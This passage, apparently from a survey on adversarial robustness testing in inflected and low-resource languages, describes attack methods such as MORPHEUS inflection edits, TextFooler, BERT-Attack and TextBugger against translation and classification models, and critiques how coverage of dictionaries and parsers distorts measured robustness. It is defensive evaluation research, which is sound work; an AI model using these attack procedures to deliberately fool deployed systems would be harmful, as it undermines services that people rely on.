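The parser without tags still performed fairly well. The score of the one that relied on a tagger fell twice as much, mostly because the tagger's errors carried over to the parser, as happens when tools are chained. With every content word misspelled, that parser scored 59.2%, but it scored 72.5% when Muñoz-Ortiz and Vilares gave it tags predicted from the clean text.

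A tester who wants to combine edits therefore needs to parse and restructure the clean sentence before adding typos. This does not help if the original text is already full of errors. The parsers in this study did not use pretrained models such as BERT, which may cope better. The study also tested only misspellings, not wrong inflections. A real but wrong form, such as *walks* for *walk*, could mislead the tagger more than a misspelling because it gives clear evidence for the wrong analysis.

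### How accurate inflectors are

Published accuracy figures for inflectors have often been too high to guide this kind of work. Kodner and colleagues showed in 2023 that the figures depend heavily on how researchers choose the test words, and in particular on whether the set of features in a test item (past tense, say) appeared with other verbs in the training data.

They trained four inflection systems on small samples of Arabic, English, German, Spanish, Swahili and Turkish. In one version of the experiment, average accuracy was 79.6% for familiar sets of features but only 31.1% for new ones. At those rates, an inflector would score about 75% overall if 90% of the test items had familiar feature sets, and about 55% if half did. When test items were drawn at random, as is usual, an average of 80% had familiar feature sets with the small training samples and 96% with larger ones.

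An inflectional attack is likely to run into this problem, because the search described earlier tries every form of a word, including rare ones that may be missing from the training data. Kodner and colleagues cite a count of Spanish speech to children in which the second person plural of the imperfect subjunctive occurred with only two verbs in millions of words.

Drawing words at random from an inflection table also favours rare words, which in many languages are more regular than common ones. More than half of the items that Kodner and colleagues drew this way did not occur in the texts they used to count frequency. Test sentences contain many common words, so an inflector's score on rare, regular words can overstate how accurately it will inflect the words in those sentences.

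Wiemerslage and von der Wense (2025), in *Improving Low-Resource Morphological Inflection via Self-Supervised Objectives*, looked at how little data an inflector can manage with. They trained small neural networks for 19 languages and counted a form as correct only if every letter matched:

| Training data per language | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 200 to 600 inflected forms | 5% |
| The same, plus 5,000 unlabelled words | up to 52% |
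| 1,000 inflected forms | 64% |
| The same, plus 5,000 unlabelled words | up to 76% |

The researchers took unlabelled words from treebanks, without lemmas or features, and trained the network to copy them or fill in hidden letters. Copying is useful training because most of an inflected form is usually identical to its lemma, and a network trained on a few hundred examples has not yet learned even that.

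The 5% reflects the limits of this type of network more than those of training on so few examples. In the small condition, with 500 training items, the systems that Kodner and colleagues tested produced 70% to 80% of forms correctly when the features were familiar, although the languages and tests were different. Some of those systems had a built-in tendency to copy. A tester with a few hundred forms should therefore choose the method carefully before giving up.

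Even the best average in the table is low for attacks that need several tools. Suppose making a sentence passive requires four relations from a parser as good as the Coptic one, and two new word forms from an inflector that is right 76% of the time. If the errors are independent, the tools get every step right in about a fifth of the edits. The rest are wrong or correct by luck, and someone who speaks the language has to find the wrong ones.

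### Why annotation is slow

Building a treebank begins with decisions about the grammar as a whole. *Development of Assamese treebank and its application to syntactic modeling*, from ÚFAL, Charles University's linguistics institute in Prague, sets out the steps. The annotator has to work out how the UD guidelines apply to Assamese, write rules for that language, and find solutions for constructions the guidelines do not fit. The result should agree with the treebanks of related languages. The annotator must also find text that others may freely redistribute, preferably of several kinds.

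Annotators must then give each word a lemma, a part of speech, a set of features, a head and a relation, so even the 871 tokens of the Assamese treebank in UD 2.18 took more than 4,000 decisions. Kaushik Sengupta made the annotations by hand, and five others supervised and revised them. Annotators of a language's first treebank usually have no parser whose output they could correct instead.

The good tools for Czech took decades of work. *MorfFlex* (Hlaváčová, Mikulová et al., 2026) describes a Czech dictionary that Jan Hajič began in the late 1980s for a spelling checker. It was later used in commercial text search, and linguists still maintain it by hand. It now has 1,058,079 lemmas and 126.9 million entries, each consisting of a word form, its lemma and its grammatical features. UniMorph 4.0 has fewer inflected forms than that across all its languages combined.

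Nobody typed in 127 million entries. The linguists store the beginning of a word together with a code for the pattern it follows, and a program expands this in two steps. For *létat* ("to fly"), they store *lét* and the code ATN:

1. The code produces 20 records for the verb and words derived from it, such as *létání* (the noun "flying") and *létající* (the adjective "flying"). Each record has its own inflection pattern.
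2. The inflection patterns produce all the forms of these words, 3,096 entries in total.

Words with irregular forms need extra lines. *Ocet* ("vinegar") has one line for its regular forms and separate ones for *octa* and *octě*.

The dictionary works as both an analyser and an inflector. The linguists allow only one word form for each combination of lemma and features, so a program that looks up a combination always gets a single answer. Where Czech has standard and colloquial variants of the same form, the linguists number them to keep them apart.

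A treebank could not have replaced this work. The Prague treebank, which linguists annotated with the dictionary's help, has 3.9 million tokens but only 97,101 different lemmas, less than a tenth of the number in the dictionary. Even so, it is far larger than most treebanks in UD. According to *Meet UD_Czech-PDTC* (2026), its original version was about ten times their size, and the current version is more than twice as large as the original.

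The dictionary and the treebank also improved each other. Annotators used the dictionary to label words consistently, and programmers trained taggers and parsers on the labeled text. Hlaváčová and colleagues have released the program that expands the patterns, and the same design has since been used for other languages with rich inflection. A new language would still need someone who knows its grammar well enough to write the patterns and assign each word to the right one.

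## How the size of a dictionary changes the measured robustness

A larger dictionary lets a tester edit more words, so the same attack will usually look more damaging. Jayanthi and Pratapa encountered this problem when they extended MORPHEUS to eleven languages. Their attack reduced the BLEU score of a Russian-to-English translation system by 54%, but it reduced the score of a similar system for Ukrainian, a closely related language, by less than 1%.

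### The attack in eleven languages

The original MORPHEUS settles on the worst form of one word before it moves to the next. Jayanthi and Pratapa replaced this search with random sampling, which was almost 20 times faster because the translation system could process many candidates at once:

1. For each noun, verb and adjective, look up the other forms in UniMorph. (Some tables cover fewer parts of speech. The German one had only nouns and verbs.)
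2. For words that UniMorph lacks, generate the forms with an inflector trained on UniMorph's tables.
3. Pick one form at random for each of these words to make an edited sentence. Do this 50 times.
4. Translate the edited sentences and score each translation with chrF, which resembles BLEU but compares short sequences of letters instead of words. Keep the sentence with the lowest score.
5. If no edited sentence scores lower than the original, keep the original.

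Because of step 5, a sentence that the program cannot edit counts exactly like a sentence that the model translates well despite the edits.

The inflector was *Unimorph_Inflect* (Anastasopoulos and Neubig, 2019). Jayanthi and Pratapa used only languages in which it got more than 80% of forms right. According to its documentation, it scored between 84% and 100% in the eleven languages they chose, but only 48% in Basque, 32% in Quechua and 23% in Arabic. Of the twelve Indian languages, only Hindi is on its list, at 78% and for verbs only. The study therefore covers languages with fairly good tools, though some had little text for training a translation system.

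Even a high score on this list may be misleading for step 2. The developers tested each language on 1,000 forms held back from its table, so the inflector had probably seen other forms of many of the same words. Words missing from the table altogether are harder to inflect. In one Estonian sentence, the attack changed *laste* ("children's") to *laptegs*, which is not a word.

Jayanthi and Pratapa trained a separate system for each language on translated TED talks. The table shows the BLEU scores before and after the attack. The dictionary sizes come from *UniMorph 2.0*. Jayanthi and Pratapa used a later release, but the sizes they report for four of these languages are about the same.

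| Language | Training sentences | Lemmas | Forms | BLEU before and after | Drop | Noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 208,000 | 28,068 | 473,481 | 25.6 → 11.7 | 54% | 1.03 |
| Turkish | 182,000 | 3,579 | 275,460 | 27.8 → 18.9 | 32% | 1.43 |
| Georgian | 13,000 | 3,782 | 74,412 | 5.8 → 4.9 | 16% | 2.49 |
| Hebrew | 211,000 | 510 | 13,818 | 40.1 → 33.9 | 15% | 1.56 |
| Czech | 103,000 | 5,125 | 134,527 | 29.4 → 26.6 | 9% | 2.11 |
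| Slovenian | 19,000 | 2,535 | 60,110 | 11.5 → 10.5 | 9% | 3.23 |
| German | 168,000 | 15,060 | 179,339 | 34.2 → 31.3 | 8% | 1.82 |
| Estonian | 10,000 | 886 | 38,215 | 6.7 → 6.5 | 2% | 4.72 |
| Ukrainian | 108,000 | 1,493 | 20,904 | 25.8 → 25.7 | 0.7% | 2.96 |
| Lithuanian | 41,000 | 1,458 | 34,130 | 18.9 → 18.8 | 0.3% | 3.42 |
| Swedish | 56,000 | 10,553 | 78,411 | 36.9 → 36.8 | 0.2% | 3.48 |

### What the drops follow

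Jayanthi and Pratapa conclude that the drop depends on how much of the text they could edit, which depends on the size of the language's UniMorph dictionary and not on how rich its inflection is. The median number of edits per sentence was five in Russian, one in Turkish, and at most one in every other language. The attack could edit very few sentences in Swedish, Lithuanian, Ukrainian and Estonian, the four languages with the smallest drops.

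The link between edits and drops is convincing, but dictionary size explains only part of it. The four Slavic languages rank in the same order by drop as by number of lemmas (Russian, Czech, Slovenian, Ukrainian). But Swedish has 10,553 lemmas and almost no drop, while Hebrew has 510 lemmas and a drop of 15%. Across all eleven languages, the rank correlation between lemmas and drop is only about 0.25, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Using the number of forms instead raises it to 0.48. With so few languages, either figure could be due to chance.

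The Swedish result is odd because the inflector scored 96% in Swedish and should have filled the gaps in the dictionary. The program may have been unable to identify the lemmas of many words in the text, and it cannot use the inflector without them.

In German, the drop in score varied widely even with the same dictionary. Jayanthi and Pratapa also attacked a much stronger ready-made German system on news text, and its score fell 31%, from 48.4 to 33.4, compared with 8% for the system trained on TED talks. Both the text and the model differed, so it is unclear which caused the larger drop.

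The claim that rich inflection plays no role is even weaker. Jayanthi and Pratapa measured richness by dividing the number of lemmas by the number of forms, so a lower figure means more forms per lemma. For Hebrew, they got 0.044 (about 23 forms per lemma) when they counted entries in UniMorph, but 0.191 (about 5) when they counted words from the TED talks. Because the measure varies so much with the word list, it is weak evidence against a role for inflection. The total number of forms also depends on richness, since it equals the number of lemmas times the average number of forms per lemma.

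Russian and Ukrainian provide better evidence that the dictionary matters, because their grammars are so similar. UniMorph had almost 19 times as many lemmas for Russian as for Ukrainian. This gap was specific to UniMorph. *An Electronic Ukrainian Dictionary as a Derussification Tool* (Starko and Rysin, 2025) describes VESUM, a dictionary with over 430,000 lemmas and more than 6.5 million word forms. The Ukrainian Wikipedia's search engine has used VESUM since 2017, so a version of it existed when Jayanthi and Pratapa ran their test. If they had used it, they would almost certainly have measured a larger drop for the same translation system.

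In the tests by Mudryi and Ignatenko described earlier, TextFooler and BERT-Attack lowered the accuracy of every Ukrainian classifier by more than ten points. Those tests used different tasks and many bad synonyms, but they give little reason to think that models of Ukrainian are nearly immune to attack.

The Czech results may also be out of date. UniMorph now has about 800,000 Czech lemmas, up from 5,125, so repeating the attack on the same system today could make it look much more fragile than it did in 2021.

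### The noise ratio

Russian had by far the largest drop, yet Jayanthi and Pratapa describe the Russian system as quite robust. Their reason is the flaw in BLEU noted earlier: a system loses points for correctly translating an edit, such as a change from singular to plural. To allow for this, they used the noise ratio, which Anastasopoulos introduced in *An Analysis of Source-Side Grammatical Errors in NMT* (2019):

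$$NR = \frac{100 - \text{BLEU}(t, t')}{100 - \text{BLEU}(s, s')}$$

Here $s$ is the original sentence, $s'$ is the edited one, and $t$ and $t'$ are the system's translations of them. The fraction divides the change in the output by the change in the input. Suppose the two inputs have a BLEU score of 70 against each other, a change of 30. If the two outputs also score 70, the ratio is 1. If they score 40, the output changed by 60, twice as much as the input, and the ratio is 2.

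Jayanthi and Pratapa treat a ratio of about 1 as ideal. Burnyshev, Kostenok and Zaytsev (2023) similarly consider a translation model robust if its output changes in proportion to the input. By this standard, the order of the languages almost reverses. Russian has the best ratio, at 1.03, while Swedish and Estonian, which barely lost any BLEU, have the worst, at 3.48 and 4.72.

The ratio corrects a real flaw, but it can understate the damage when an attack edits the input heavily. The numerator cannot exceed 100. If heavy editing lowers the score between the two inputs to 20, the denominator is 80, and the ratio can be at most 1.25 even if the system produces complete nonsense. One attack changed four of the seven words in *Moy dedushka byl neobychaynym chelovekom togo vremeni* ("My grandfather was an extraordinary man of that time"), producing *Moy dedushka budyo neobychayna chelovekov togo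 vremi*, in which *budyo* and *vremi* are not Russian words. The system translated it as "My grandfather is incredibly harmful". The two Russian sentences share no sequence of three words, so their BLEU score is close to 0 and the ratio cannot rise much above 1. The paper lists this sentence among its good examples of attacks, but the slides for the talk, *A Study of Morphological Robustness of NMT* (2021), use it to illustrate the problem with not limiting the number of edits.

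Light editing, by contrast, raises the ratio. When Anastasopoulos ran a single English-German system on essays with real grammatical errors, the ratio was 2.12 for the least proficient learners, who made 3.4 errors per sentence, and 3.23 for native speakers, who made 1.8. Since the system was the same, the difference came from the text. A language in which the attack can make few edits will therefore tend to get a high ratio, however good its translation system is.

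This complicates another of Jayanthi and Pratapa's findings, a very strong negative correlation between the noise ratio and the amount of training data. They conclude that systems trained on more text are more robust, which is plausible. In their table, the noise ratio has a rank correlation of −0.83 with training data, but it has the same correlation with the BLEU drop, which depends heavily on how much the attack could edit. Eleven languages are too few to separate the two explanations.

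Differences in sentence length also distort comparisons of the ratio across languages. A Turkish sentence often has fewer words than its English translation, so one changed word is a larger share of the input than of the output, which lowers the ratio. Anastasopoulos suggested adjusting for the average difference in length.

A fairer comparison holds the number of edits fixed. Jayanthi and Pratapa grouped the edited sentences by number of edits and measured the share in each group whose translation stayed exactly the same. In Ukrainian, this share fell to zero quickly as edits increased, while in Russian some translations stayed the same after many more edits. The Russian system, which had almost twice as much training data, therefore also looks more robust than the Ukrainian one on this measure.

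### Real errors and training on edited text

Jayanthi and Pratapa also tested the ready-made Russian and German systems on text written by language learners, in which annotators had marked and corrected the errors. For each language, they compared the system's translation of the fully corrected text with its translation of a version that kept only the inflection errors. The BLEU scores were 85.8 for Russian and 89.6 for German, where 100 would mean identical translations. Most of the differences they inspected by hand were reasonable responses to the change in the input.

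The learners' errors did little damage, although the attack had cut the Russian system's score on news text from 38.3 to 18.5. The news scores are on a different scale from the learner scores because the news test used human translations as references. Any learner sentences without an inflection error would also have scored 100 and raised the average. The difference is still large, and Anastasopoulos's English results are consistent with it. Among sentences with a single error, wrong verb inflections and subject-verb agreement errors left the German translation unchanged 22% of the time, compared with an average of 11% across all error types. The attack's search, by contrast, picks the worst of up to 50 variants and can change every content word, which few learners would do.

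Jayanthi and Pratapa tried to train a more robust system by adding attacked sentences to the Slovenian training data, but the score under attack fell slightly, from 10.5 to 10.3. They suspect that 19,000 training sentences were too few. Slovenian was also a poor choice for this test, because the attack had lowered the original system's score by only one point, leaving very little to recover. They did not have the computing power to try the other languages.

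### A simple model of coverage

The effect of missing tools on a robustness score is easy to approximate. Let $c$ be the edit coverage (the share of test sentences that the tools can edit), and let $d$ be the average drop in the sentences they do edit. The other sentences lose nothing, so the measured drop $D$ is roughly

$$D \approx c \times d$$

Suppose that two translation systems are equally fragile and lose 40% of their score on each edited sentence. If the tools for the first language can edit 90% of sentences, the measured drop is 36%. If the tools for the second language can edit only 5%, it is 2%. A reader who saw only these two results would conclude that the second system is far more robust. (BLEU pools word counts over the whole test set instead of averaging over sentences, so the formula is only approximate for translation.)

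The true distortion is probably larger, because a bigger dictionary also increases $d$, letting the attack change more words in each sentence. Translations change more often as errors accumulate. In the English essays, 32% of sentences with one error had the same translation as the corrected version, compared with 13% with two errors and 6% with three. More editable words also give the search more possible edits. A sentence with one editable word that has three other forms allows only three edits, so most of the 50 samples will be repeats. A sentence with five editable words, each with five other forms, allows 7,775, so nearly every sample will test a different edit.

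Dividing the measured drop by $c$ corrects for low coverage only if the sentences that the tools can edit resemble the ones they cannot. In the example, 2% divided by 0.05 gives the correct 40%. In practice, the two groups of sentences usually differ, for several reasons.

The choice of words in the dictionary can also affect the measured robustness. Most UniMorph tables come from Wiktionary, where volunteers decide which words to add. *UniMorph 3.0* (McCarthy, Kirov and colleagues, 2020) reports that earlier versions lacked some common words, such as the German *Tisch* ("table"). If the words an attack can edit are mostly rare, the model may have trouble with them for reasons unrelated to inflection.

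Sentence length also matters. If each word has a 1% chance of being editable, a five-word sentence has about a 5% chance of containing at least one editable word, but a 40-word sentence has a 33% chance. The edited sentences will therefore be longer than average, and a single wrong ending in a long sentence may do relatively little harm.

Covered and uncovered sentences can also differ in which part of speech the tester can edit. Suppose a dictionary contains only verbs and covers 5% of the sentences, and performance on those sentences drops by 40%. The measured drop across all sentences is then $0.05 \times 40\% = 2\%$. Suppose performance on the other 95% would drop by only 10% if the tester could edit their nouns. With complete tools, the overall drop would be $0.05 \times 40\% + 0.95 \times 10\% = 11.5\%$. Dividing the measured 2% by the coverage gives 40%, which is more than three times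 the drop with complete tools.

Dividing by coverage also magnifies random error. At 5% coverage, a measured drop of 2%, with a margin of one point either way, becomes a corrected drop of 40% with a margin of 20 points either way. The corrected figure is therefore almost uninformative about the model when coverage is very low.

### Polish, Czech and English

Synonym attacks also depend on word lists, so coverage could distort their results in the same way. Walkowiak, Klonowski and colleagues (2025) compared Polish and Czech, which are heavily inflected, with English in *Unpacking Robustness in Inflectional Languages*. They trained a BERT-type model for each language on two tasks, sorting texts by topic and judging whether reviews are positive or negative, and ran four attacks. TextFooler (with word vectors) and BERT-Attack (with a language model) find replacement words as described earlier.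 TextBugger misspells words or replaces letters with similar-looking characters, and sometimes swaps in a word with a similar vector. WordNetTextFooler takes synonyms from a wordnet (a dictionary that groups words by meaning) and uses the Polish wordnet to account for inflection.

Walkowiak and colleagues kept an edited text only if an embedding model gave it a similarity of at least 90% to the original. The last four columns show the points of accuracy lost:

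| Task and language | Classes | Words per text | TextBugger | TextFooler | WordNetTextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic, English | 4 | 38 | 1.9 | 8.4 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Topic, Polish | 34 | 186 | 5.1 | 8.5 | 5.1 | 2.0 |
| Topic, Czech | 37 | 247 | 5.4 | 10.8 | 0.9 | 4.2 |
| Reviews, English | 2 | 211 | 10.3 | 19.7 | 9.4 | 4.5 |
| Reviews, Polish | 2 | 129 | 7.7 | 9.7 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
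| Reviews, Czech | 3 | 50 | 8.0 | 22.6 | 1.8 | 3.0 |

Walkowiak and colleagues conclude that English was the most robust language on topics and the least robust on reviews. This is true for TextBugger, but less so for the other attacks. On topics, TextFooler did almost the same damage in English and Polish, and on reviews it did the most damage in Czech. Walkowiak and colleagues also call TextBugger the most damaging attack, although TextFooler caused the largest loss in every row.

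WordNetTextFooler probably did little damage in Czech because it could find few Czech synonyms. In English and Polish, it did between 33% and 60% as much damage as TextFooler. In Czech, it did only 8% as much on both tasks, even though both attacks targeted the same models and texts. A Czech model lost 22.6 points to another synonym attack, so it isn't robust to synonyms. Walkowiak and colleagues don't report how many words each attack could replace, which would show whether this explanation is right.

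Missing synonyms cannot explain the whole table, because BERT-Attack uses no dictionary and its ordering of the languages still changes between tasks. The test sets may account for much of the reversal. In topic classification, the English texts were by far the shortest and had only four possible labels, so an attack had few words to change and few wrong labels it could cause. In review classification, the English texts were the longest. Length is not the only factor, since the loss on the short Czech reviews was large, but none of these comparisons isolates the effect of inflection.

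TextFooler's results in Polish and Czech may also partly reflect inflection errors. Mudryi and Ignatenko found that in ordinary Ukrainian word vectors, a word's nearest neighbours are often other forms of that word, and the same may be true in Polish and Czech.

Walkowiak and colleagues also searched for the parts of a model that process inflection. They trained the multilingual model XLM-RoBERTa on Polish and English reviews, then looked for circuits, small sets of connected components that can do most of a task by themselves. To find them, they replaced a noun in each review with a synonym and measured which connections affected the model's answer. The Polish synonyms were either nouns with the same form in several cases or nouns with regular case endings. Five attention heads (components that combine information from different words) in the model's first layer consistently appeared in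 the circuits for nouns with regular endings and were absent from the other Polish circuits, so they probably respond to inflection.

Walkowiak and colleagues then tested the circuits on attacked reviews. Averaged over six circuit sizes, the inflection circuit scored highest under all four attacks, with 55% to 59% correct, compared with 49% to 54% for the other Polish circuit. They take this as evidence that handling inflection makes a model more robust. However, guessing would give about 50%, and most of the advantage comes from the smallest circuits, which have 50 connections. Averaged over the five larger sizes, both Polish circuits scored between 46% and 54%. The smallest inflection circuit also got 89% correct on unattacked text, against 70% for the other Polish circuit, so it may have scored higher under attack only because it was a better circuit to begin with.

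## Ways to test without the missing tools

The quickest way to test without a tool is to skip the step that needs it. Lent did this to run the synonym attack TextFooler in 70 languages. Lent classifies 29 of them as low-resource, 33 as medium-resource and 8 as high-resource.

### Attacking without the quality checks

The English version of TextFooler uses four resources that many of these languages lack:

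| English TextFooler | Lent's version |
|---|---|
| Skips words on a stop-word list (*the*, *of* and so on) | Has no list, so it can replace any word |
| Finds synonyms with word vectors made for that purpose, with a similarity of at least 0.7 | Uses general-purpose FastText vectors, which exist for 157 languages, with a similarity of at least 0.6 |
| Uses a tagger to check that the new word has the same part of speech | Has no check, because only 45 of the 70 languages had a readily available tagger |
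| Uses a sentence encoder to pick the successful edit closest in meaning to the original | Keeps the first edit that changes the label |

The models under attack sorted short texts by topic. One test set consisted of Bible verses and the other of sentences from Wikimedia sites such as Wikinews. The table shows attack success rates for the 45 languages that all the models had seen in training. The taggers played no part in this selection. XLM-R large is a multilingual model, while each small model was trained on 5 megabytes of text in a single language.

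| Attack and model | Texts | Low-resource | Medium | High-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, XLM-R large | Wikimedia | 39% | 34% | 26% |
| | Bible | 58% | 64% | 58% |
| TextFooler, small models | Wikimedia | 84% | 90% | 77% |
| | Bible | 84% | 85% | 82% |
| Round-trip translation, XLM-R large | Wikimedia | 13% | 15% | 11% |
| | Bible | 20% | 23% | 18% |

On the Wikimedia texts, XLM-R large was more fragile in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones, but on the Bible verses there was no difference. Only eight of the 45 languages are low-resource and only seven are high-resource, and success rates varied a lot within each group, so the table is weak evidence for or against an effect of resource level. The test may also underestimate fragility in low-resource languages, because if the word vectors cover fewer words in a language, the attack has fewer replacements to try.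 This is the coverage problem from the previous section.

Round-trip translation needs only a translation system. Lent translated each text into Zulu and back, then gave the result to the classifier. The success rates were much lower, and Lent warns that tests based on simple translation may underestimate how fragile models are. But part of the difference comes from the search, since TextFooler considers up to 50 replacements for a word, while the round trip produces only one version of the text. Translation can rearrange a sentence, so it probably produces some structural edits, but the tester can't choose which ones.

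To check the TextFooler edits, Lent asked one fluent speaker per language to judge ten edited Wikimedia texts in each of eight languages: English, Chinese, Hindi, Hungarian, Bengali, Danish, Haitian Creole and Norwegian. Of these 80 texts, 36.25% were fluent and grammatical, 31.25% were only awkward, and 32.5% were ungrammatical, but 93.75% kept their original topic. Because the sample is small, the true share that kept their topic could be from about 86% to 97%.

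The edits preserved so many labels partly because a text's meaning can change without changing its topic. Even the Russian edit that made the player support the coach would have passed, since the text is still about sport. The 93.75% therefore applies only to topic classification, and Lent's success rates are not comparable with those of a carefully filtered English attack.

This method produces some inflectional edits by accident. The speakers put about a third of the changes in a category that included wrong case endings and wrong verb forms. A speaker could count the successful edits that changed only an ending, to estimate roughly how often inflection alone fools the model. But the attack does not search for such edits, so it could easily miss the endings that do the most damage. It also never changes the word order.

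### Putting people in the loop

Cao, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts*, kept the automatic attacks but had people decide which edits to accept. Their system, HITL-GAT, works in four stages, which they went through for Tibetan:

1. Train the models. Cao and colleagues trained a model called Tibetan-BERT and three sizes of another model, CINO, to sort news headlines into 12 topics and to label sentences as positive or negative.
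2. Attack one of them. They ran three attacks on Tibetan-BERT. TSAttacker replaces a syllable with one that has a similar vector. TSTricker takes new syllables or words from language models that guess a hidden part of the text. TSCheater swaps in syllables that look alike.
3. Filter and rate the edits. A program discarded every edit that changed more than 10% of the characters. Three annotators then rated the rest from 1 to 5 for how closely they matched the original in appearance or meaning. An edit entered the benchmark, called AdvTS, only if all three gave it a 4 or 5.
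4. Test the other models on the accepted edits.

The three CINO models got between 55.7% and 57.3% right, while guessing would give about 29% on average. Without their accuracy on the same texts before the edits, these scores don't show how much harm the edits did. The edits were also aimed at Tibetan-BERT, and as the MORPHEUS experiments showed, edits made for one model do less damage to others. Cao and colleagues designed the system so that testers can repeat the process when a new model appears, which would solve this second problem if they also attack the new model.

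Rating takes a long time because most automatic edits are unusable. About 90% of those generated for AdvGLUE, an English benchmark, changed the meaning or left the annotators divided, and Cao and colleagues came to the same conclusion for Tibetan. At that rate, 1,000 accepted edits would require 10,000 candidates, or 30,000 ratings at three per candidate. At 25 seconds each, the ratings would take about 208 hours, less the time saved by filtering out some candidates first.

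The filter also limits which edits the benchmark can contain. *The waiter ignored the guests.* has 30 characters, so an edit may change up to three of them. *The waiter ignores the guests.* passes, but *It was the guests that the waiter ignored.* doesn't. A tester who wants structural edits would have to replace the filter. Inflectional edits could pass the existing filter, but none of the three attacks targets them. A swapped syllable may carry grammatical information, but the benchmark would not record this.

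People could also write the edits by hand. Cao and colleagues consider this too laborious for adversarial questions, which have to be written from scratch, but changing a word's ending is much quicker. At one minute per edit, a speaker could write 1,000 in about 17 hours without an inflector or parser, and would know while writing each one whether the answer stays the same. This would produce a fixed set of edits instead of a search for the most damaging one, so the test would be closer to the random baseline in the MORPHEUS study than to MORPHEUS.

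### Building a parser or an inflector

A small team can build a treebank large enough to train a usable parser without the decades of work that went into Czech. *AfriSUD* (Buzaaba, Dione and colleagues, 2026) presents treebanks for nine African languages, with 464 to 1,491 sentences each. A coordinator and two annotators, all native speakers, worked on each language, and the project paid each annotator $750. Swahili, which has no treebank in UD 2.18, now has 1,491 annotated sentences. The treebanks use a variant of the UD scheme that a program can convert to UD.

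Guan, Buzaaba and Fellbaum (2026), in *Dependency Parsing Across the Resource Spectrum*, trained four types of parser on seven of these treebanks and on five larger ones for other languages. The table shows the best result for eight of the languages. As before, the last column gives the LAS raised to the fourth power, for an edit that depends on four relations.

| Language | Training sentences | LAS | Usable edits, if errors are independent |
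|---|---|---|---|
| Xhosa | 369 | 70.4% | 25% |
| Hausa | 690 | 80.8% | 43% |
| Yoruba | 694 | 77.8% | 37% |
| Wolof | 736 | 79.6% | 40% |
| Kinyarwanda | 1,098 | 76.2% | 34% |
| Swahili | 1,187 | 79.5% | 40% |
| Turkish | 4,508 | 73.1% | 29% |
| French | 10,000 | 95.8% | 84% |

A few hundred sentences were enough for parsers of most of the African languages to match or slightly outperform the Coptic parser described earlier. A speaker checking the output would still have to reject more than half of the passive sentences.

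An older parser based on an LSTM did better than parsers built on pretrained models when there was little training data. Guan and colleagues estimate that the newer parsers catch up at around 850 to 1,340 training sentences, depending on the model. But the comparison may favour the LSTM parser, because it received the correct part-of-speech tags as input and the newer ones apparently did not. A tester working with new text would have only predicted tags, so the LSTM parser's scores would probably be lower in practice.

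Some of the parsers' errors are debatable. In a sample of Kinyarwanda sentences, the two annotators gave the same head and relation to only 76% of the words before they discussed their disagreements. The Kinyarwanda parser agrees with the final treebank about as often.

The errors are more common in some parts of the grammar than in others. Buzaaba and colleagues found that wrong labels often occurred in possessives, in markers of tense and aspect, and in serial verb constructions, where several verbs in a row act as one predicate. A structural attack built on such a parser would therefore work worst on some of the constructions that most distinguish these languages from English.

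### Stretching a small treebank

If there are only about a hundred annotated sentences, a program can multiply them. Vania and colleagues tried this for North Sámi, spoken in northern Scandinavia. One method was to crop and rotate the sentences, as described earlier. Another was to swap words for others with the same part of speech, grammatical features and relation. This can turn *He borrowed a book from the library* into *He wore a umbrella from the library*, which is nonsense but has the same tree. They also trained parsers on Finnish and North Sámi together. These are the LAS results:

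| Training data | With 141 North Sámi sentences | With 1,128 |
|---|---|---|
| North Sámi only | 18.5% | 53.3% |
| With cropping and rotation | 27.1% | 56.0% |
| With word swaps | 27.8% | 56.3% |
| With Finnish | 34.7% | 61.3% |
| With Finnish, cropping and rotation | 37.3% | 60.9% |
| With Finnish and word swaps | 35.4% | 61.7% |

Word swaps gave the largest gain from edited sentences alone, 9.3 points. The paper's introduction attributes this gain to cropping and rotation, which added 8.6. Finnish data helped more than either method, even though only 6.5% of the words in the North Sámi text also occur in it. Vania and colleagues think the parser learned about word order from Finnish.

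Annotating more sentences helped more than all these methods combined. The best parser with 141 annotated sentences reached 37.3%, while the plain parser with 1,128 reached 53.3%. Raising 37.3% to the fourth power gives 2% usable edits, and the best score in the table gives only 14%.

Muñoz-Ortiz, Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares (2022), in *Cross-lingual Inflection as a Data Augmentation Method for Parsing*, tried to make a treebank in one language resemble text in another. For Galician, they trained an inflector on the language's UniMorph tables, then ran it on the lemmas and features in a Spanish treebank, so that *emergiendo* ("emerging") became *emergendo*. They trained a parser on the resulting treebank, which has Spanish sentence structure and words that look roughly Galician.

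Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues tested ten languages this way, using treebanks from related languages. Without training sentences in the target language, the method always helped in Livvi, a relative of Finnish, always hurt in Slovenian, and had mixed effects in Faroese. When they added sentences from the target language, re-inflected treebanks were the best option in six of ten cases for one type of parser, often by a small margin. The method tended to work better in languages with larger inflection tables, but they could not identify what made it succeed or fail.

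This method was meant for languages like Kannada, which has inflection tables but no UD treebank. But the method relies on the two languages sharing words or parts of words, and the treebanks of Kannada's relatives Tamil, Telugu and Malayalam are in different scripts. Vania and colleagues found that converting both languages to one script before joint training was very effective. This might help here too, though nobody seems to have tried it.

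Newer work aims to avoid the need for a specially adapted treebank from a related language. In *Zero-shot Dependency Parsing with Unsupervised Cross-Lingual Bootstrapping*, Lowphansirikul, Rutherford and colleagues (2026) improve a multilingual model's knowledge of syntax without annotated trees. They report significantly better parsing in low-resource languages that the parser was not trained on.

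Inflectors trained on little data vary even more in accuracy than parsers. In one set of experiments by Wiemerslage and von der Wense that used unlabelled words as extra training data, the best accuracy was 80% in English, 38% in Finnish, 32% in North Sámi and 19% in Hebrew. An inflector that is right 32% of the time could still suggest forms for a speaker to correct, but an automatic attack that relied on it would mostly produce words that don't exist.

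### Using sentences that people have already analysed

A tester needs a parser only for new sentences. The sentences in a treebank already have checked trees, so a program can edit them without parsing anything. *MultiBLiMP 1.0* uses this to build 128,321 minimal pairs in 101 languages. A minimal pair consists of a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one that differ in a single feature, such as *The boys walk* and *The boys walks*. The program makes them as follows:

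1. Find a verb and its subject in a treebank.
2. Count how often verbs and subjects agree in that language. If they often don't, as with plural subjects in Turkish, leave out that type of pair.
3. Look up a form of the verb with a different number, person or gender, and put it in the sentence.
4. Keep at most 100 pairs of each type, with a mix of easy and hard sentences.

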